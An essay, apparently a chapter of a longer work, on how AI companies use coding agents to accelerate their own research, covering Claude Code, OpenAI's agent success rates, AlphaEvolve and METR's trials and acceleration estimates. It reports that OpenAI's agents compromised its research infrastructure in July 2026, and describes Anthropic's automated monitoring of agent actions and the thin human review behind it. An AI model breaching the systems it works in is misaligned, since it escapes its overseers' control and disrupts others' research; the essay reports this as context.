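A coding agent is a program that lets an AI model read a project's files, change them, run the result and try again when something fails. Anthropic's is called Claude Code. According to Gergely Orosz in the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, the engineer Boris Cherny built a prototype in September 2024, and the rest of the staff got a usable version that November. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day, and half did by the fifth day.

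Anthropic's staff had Claude Code for about three months before the company released it to the public in February 2025. Hitachi had its automatic wire bonder for about four years before other chipmakers could buy one from Shinkawa. But Hitachi's machine had to be redesigned and manufactured for sale, while Anthropic could release its program as soon as it chose to.

Many programmers at ordinary firms had already been using AI for two years when Anthropic's engineers received Claude Code. DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) dates the launch of GitHub Copilot, the first widely used programming assistant built on a large language model, to June 2022. Copilot ran on a model from OpenAI. At first it mostly suggested the next few lines of code and was not yet an agent.

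Although the engineers started quickly, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the public launch, according to the website VibeCodeHQ. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers added to the company's main codebase. That rise took 15 months, while FORTRAN took about 18 months after its release to produce more than half of the 704's instructions. Both percentages are shares of code, not of hours worked.

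Outside Anthropic, use of coding agents has grown quickly but unevenly. Anthropic reports that the proportion of projects with some coding agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) presents a survey of 1,260 social scientists, many of whom write code to analyse data. In February and March 2026, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

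Customers therefore got the tool soon after Anthropic's staff did. It is harder to tell how much less customers use it, because the GitHub figure counts a project even if an agent changed it only once.

### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) shows how uneven the automation is. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of the jobs that involved watching for faults while a model was being trained, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

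OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, explains how the company measured success at that time. An AI program reviewed records of researchers' sessions with agents, judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked, and estimated how long the work would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

These rates apply only to jobs that researchers chose to delegate. Suppose a team has 400 monitoring jobs and gives agents the 100 that look easiest. If the agents complete 79 of them, their success rate is 79%, but they have done about a fifth of the monitoring.

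The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Better models probably explain part of the rise, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, including work that nobody delegated. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was.

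The ratings range from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it represents. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. For example, Claude might find the fault in a broken data pipeline, repair it, test the repair, and ask an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

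Claude was rating its own contribution, and the boundary between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgement. The 26% also doesn't translate directly into a speedup. If those tasks no longer took any human time and AI gave no help with the rest, the overall speedup would be at most 1.35 times, by the formula from the first section. The true limit is higher because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

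OpenAI's September report contains a more direct sign of saved labour. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Requests in one of the main internal support channels also fell. OpenAI gives no total for the hours saved, but colleagues were clearly doing less of this support work than before.

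### AlphaEvolve

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, Google had been using one of its results for more than a year. An engineer supplies a program and a way to score it. AlphaEvolve then uses Google's Gemini models to generate changes, runs and scores each new version, and repeats the process with the versions that scored best. The method therefore suits problems where a computer can check the answer.

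One of these problems was how Google's Borg system should fit jobs onto machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for combining jobs so that they use up a machine's memory and processors more evenly. According to Google DeepMind, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, which would be 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million.

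AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Google performs repeatedly when training Gemini. This made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures fit the formula if the routine had taken up about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving on a three-month training run is less than a day.

Gemini models helped to speed up the training of Gemini, which is a feedback loop, but the gain was small. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

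### METR's trials

In early 2025, AI still slowed some experienced programmers down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

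METR began a larger trial that August with newer tools, but could not get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the average gain. Programmers who ran several agents at once also could not reliably say how long each task had taken.

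A later trial avoided the first problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

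This was a pilot with a single task whose result a computer could measure. But it compared one AI model with another, so if Opus 4.6 already made people faster than they were without AI, the full gain from Fable 5 is larger than 1.8 times.

The early trial also gives a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own gains. METR (2026) made this criticism of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and also objected to the survey's sample size and framing. Estimates can differ widely even within one company. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the median estimate was that AI had increased their output about fourfold. A month earlier, Amodei had put the company's total speed-up at 15 to 20%.

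### How far research has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether an AI company's progress has sped up. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

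METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
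| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure in the last row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. METR concluded that the pace had probably about doubled for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

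METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times its earlier level, or about 1.3 times using the 1.4 figure.

According to METR's researchers, faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They think other causes mattered more in late 2025. This may explain how scores were already rising faster when Amodei attributed only a small gain to AI tools in February 2026.

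Progress has also sped up for reasons other than AI companies using their own models. Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and came before coding agents were in wide use. METR's earlier period starts at about this time, so Anthropic's doubling comes on top of a pace that had already nearly doubled across the industry.

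Outsiders cannot check much of METR's case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other AI developers. Toner and colleagues had warned in January 2026 that public knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

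*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Companies that sell AI usually have a reason to exaggerate its effect, but this threshold may have given Anthropic a reason to understate it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already reached the threshold.

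Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. As the totals for different values of k showed in the section on Engelbart, one doubling is consistent both with gains that keep growing and with gains that soon level off.

Anthropic has warned that its eightfold rise in code per engineer overstates the gain in productivity, and a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR explains why. Suppose engineers used to split their time equally between code and other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects, so they would write twice as much code. To write eight times as much, they must be using at least four times as much code for each unit of other work, perhaps by testing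 more ideas that fail.

### What AI shares with earlier tools

People do nearly all AI research on computers, as they do compiler writing and chip design. A coding agent uses the same files and commands as a programmer, so a company can introduce it one task at a time. AT&T, by contrast, had to change its numbers, telephones and charges before it could make much use of automatic switches.

AI companies still get to use their models before their customers do. A three-month head start is short by historical standards, but a company can get a new one with every model it trains. *Four views of AI automation* adds that these companies can choose to shift people and computing power towards improving their own productivity. A machine tool builder in the 1970s might have wanted to improve its productivity too, but could not afford the equipment.

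An AI company does not need an outside license to use its own models for research. FANUC and IBM had similar freedom in their factories and design offices.

This freedom has practical limits. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August, it restricted its new model, Astra, to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the restrictions redirected researchers' work more than they reduced it.

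A programming mistake on an early numerically controlled machine usually wrecked only the machine or the part it was cutting. An agent with access to a company's computers can interfere with other people's research, which gives the company a reason to slow its own adoption of agents even when no law requires it.

### Where AI differs

Most of the earlier tools automated one step of a job. Compilers translated programs, TimberWolf placed gates, and automatic switches connected calls. As each tool improved, it did the same step better, and people still did the other steps.

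An AI company's use of its own models can spread from one part of its research to others. OpenAI classified its agents' work using a list of AI research tasks proposed by Epoch AI, which covers six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. In January 2026, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, their use had grown in every phase, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their work.

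This affects how long bottlenecks last. In the first section's example, a tool that did 60% of the work could make the whole job at most 2.5 times as fast, however fast the tool became. But if the next version did 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job would become 5.3 times as fast. Compilers never made that jump, because translating a program faster did not help anyone decide what the program should do.

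Better agents cannot so easily remove the bottleneck of running experiments. Suppose a researcher spends a day writing an experiment that runs on 1,000 chips for a week. If an agent writes it in an hour, the result arrives after a little over seven days instead of eight. The researcher could use the saved time to prepare more experiments, but those experiments would need more chips or have to wait, as wafers did in chip factories. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers each ran more experiments in 2026 than in 2025, but the company also had far more computing power.

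Agents use scarce computing power. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. The computing costs OpenAI less than its list price, but the company can't use the same chips for experiments at the same time.

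Another difference is that much of AI research has no quick test of success. AlphaEvolve works because engineers can measure whether a program runs faster. It is much harder to tell whether a new research direction is promising, and a mistake may take months to show.

METR included this kind of work in its November tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

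AI models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher had at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In interviews with their company, OpenAI researchers complained about agents' research judgement and said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce some of the key insights about training for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

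### Whether adoption will be slow even here

Some people expect AI to change AI companies gradually too, because a faster tool does not speed up an organisation by the same amount. Evidence from other software firms supports this. DeepTech深科技 reports that in a study of 100,000 programmers by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers, the amount of code rose about 17-fold but the amount of software only about 30%.

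In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI programming tools at different times, comparing those that had adopted a tool with those that had not yet. Agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output did not rise to match. One reason was that colleagues took longer to review the new code, asked for changes more often and left more comments. Similarly, as software took over more of chip design, engineers spent a growing share of their time on verification.

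*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* gives a different reason to expect gradual change. AI companies already put more effort into automating AI research than into automating anything else. If there were an easy way to make their researchers much faster, they would probably have found it, so the remaining delays are likely to be hard to remove. In other industries, people may still do a job by hand only because nobody has tried to automate it.

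One reply is that AI companies can automate the checking as well. Anthropic already does this to monitor its agents for dangerous actions. Its software examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and people reviewed only about 50 of them. But judging the quality of research is harder than spotting a dangerous command, and METR's results suggest that models can't yet do it reliably.

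METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relies heavily on this finding to argue that AI may soon be able to improve itself without people. Readers have to trust METR's assessment because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, but METR's staff did see the data.

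The argument that easy gains have run out also depends on the tool staying the same. An AI company that has made the best possible use of last year's model may still gain a lot from this year's. Participants in METR's fixed-task trial, for example, gained a lot from having Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6.

The change has been fast compared with the precedents. The Bell System took ten years to raise the automatic share of its telephones from 2% to 32%, and American machine tool builders had numerical control on only about 4% of their machines after two decades. Anthropic estimates that the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The comparison favors AI because an agent that leads a task still has a supervisor, but even a much stricter measure could rise several times more slowly and still be ahead of the Bell System.
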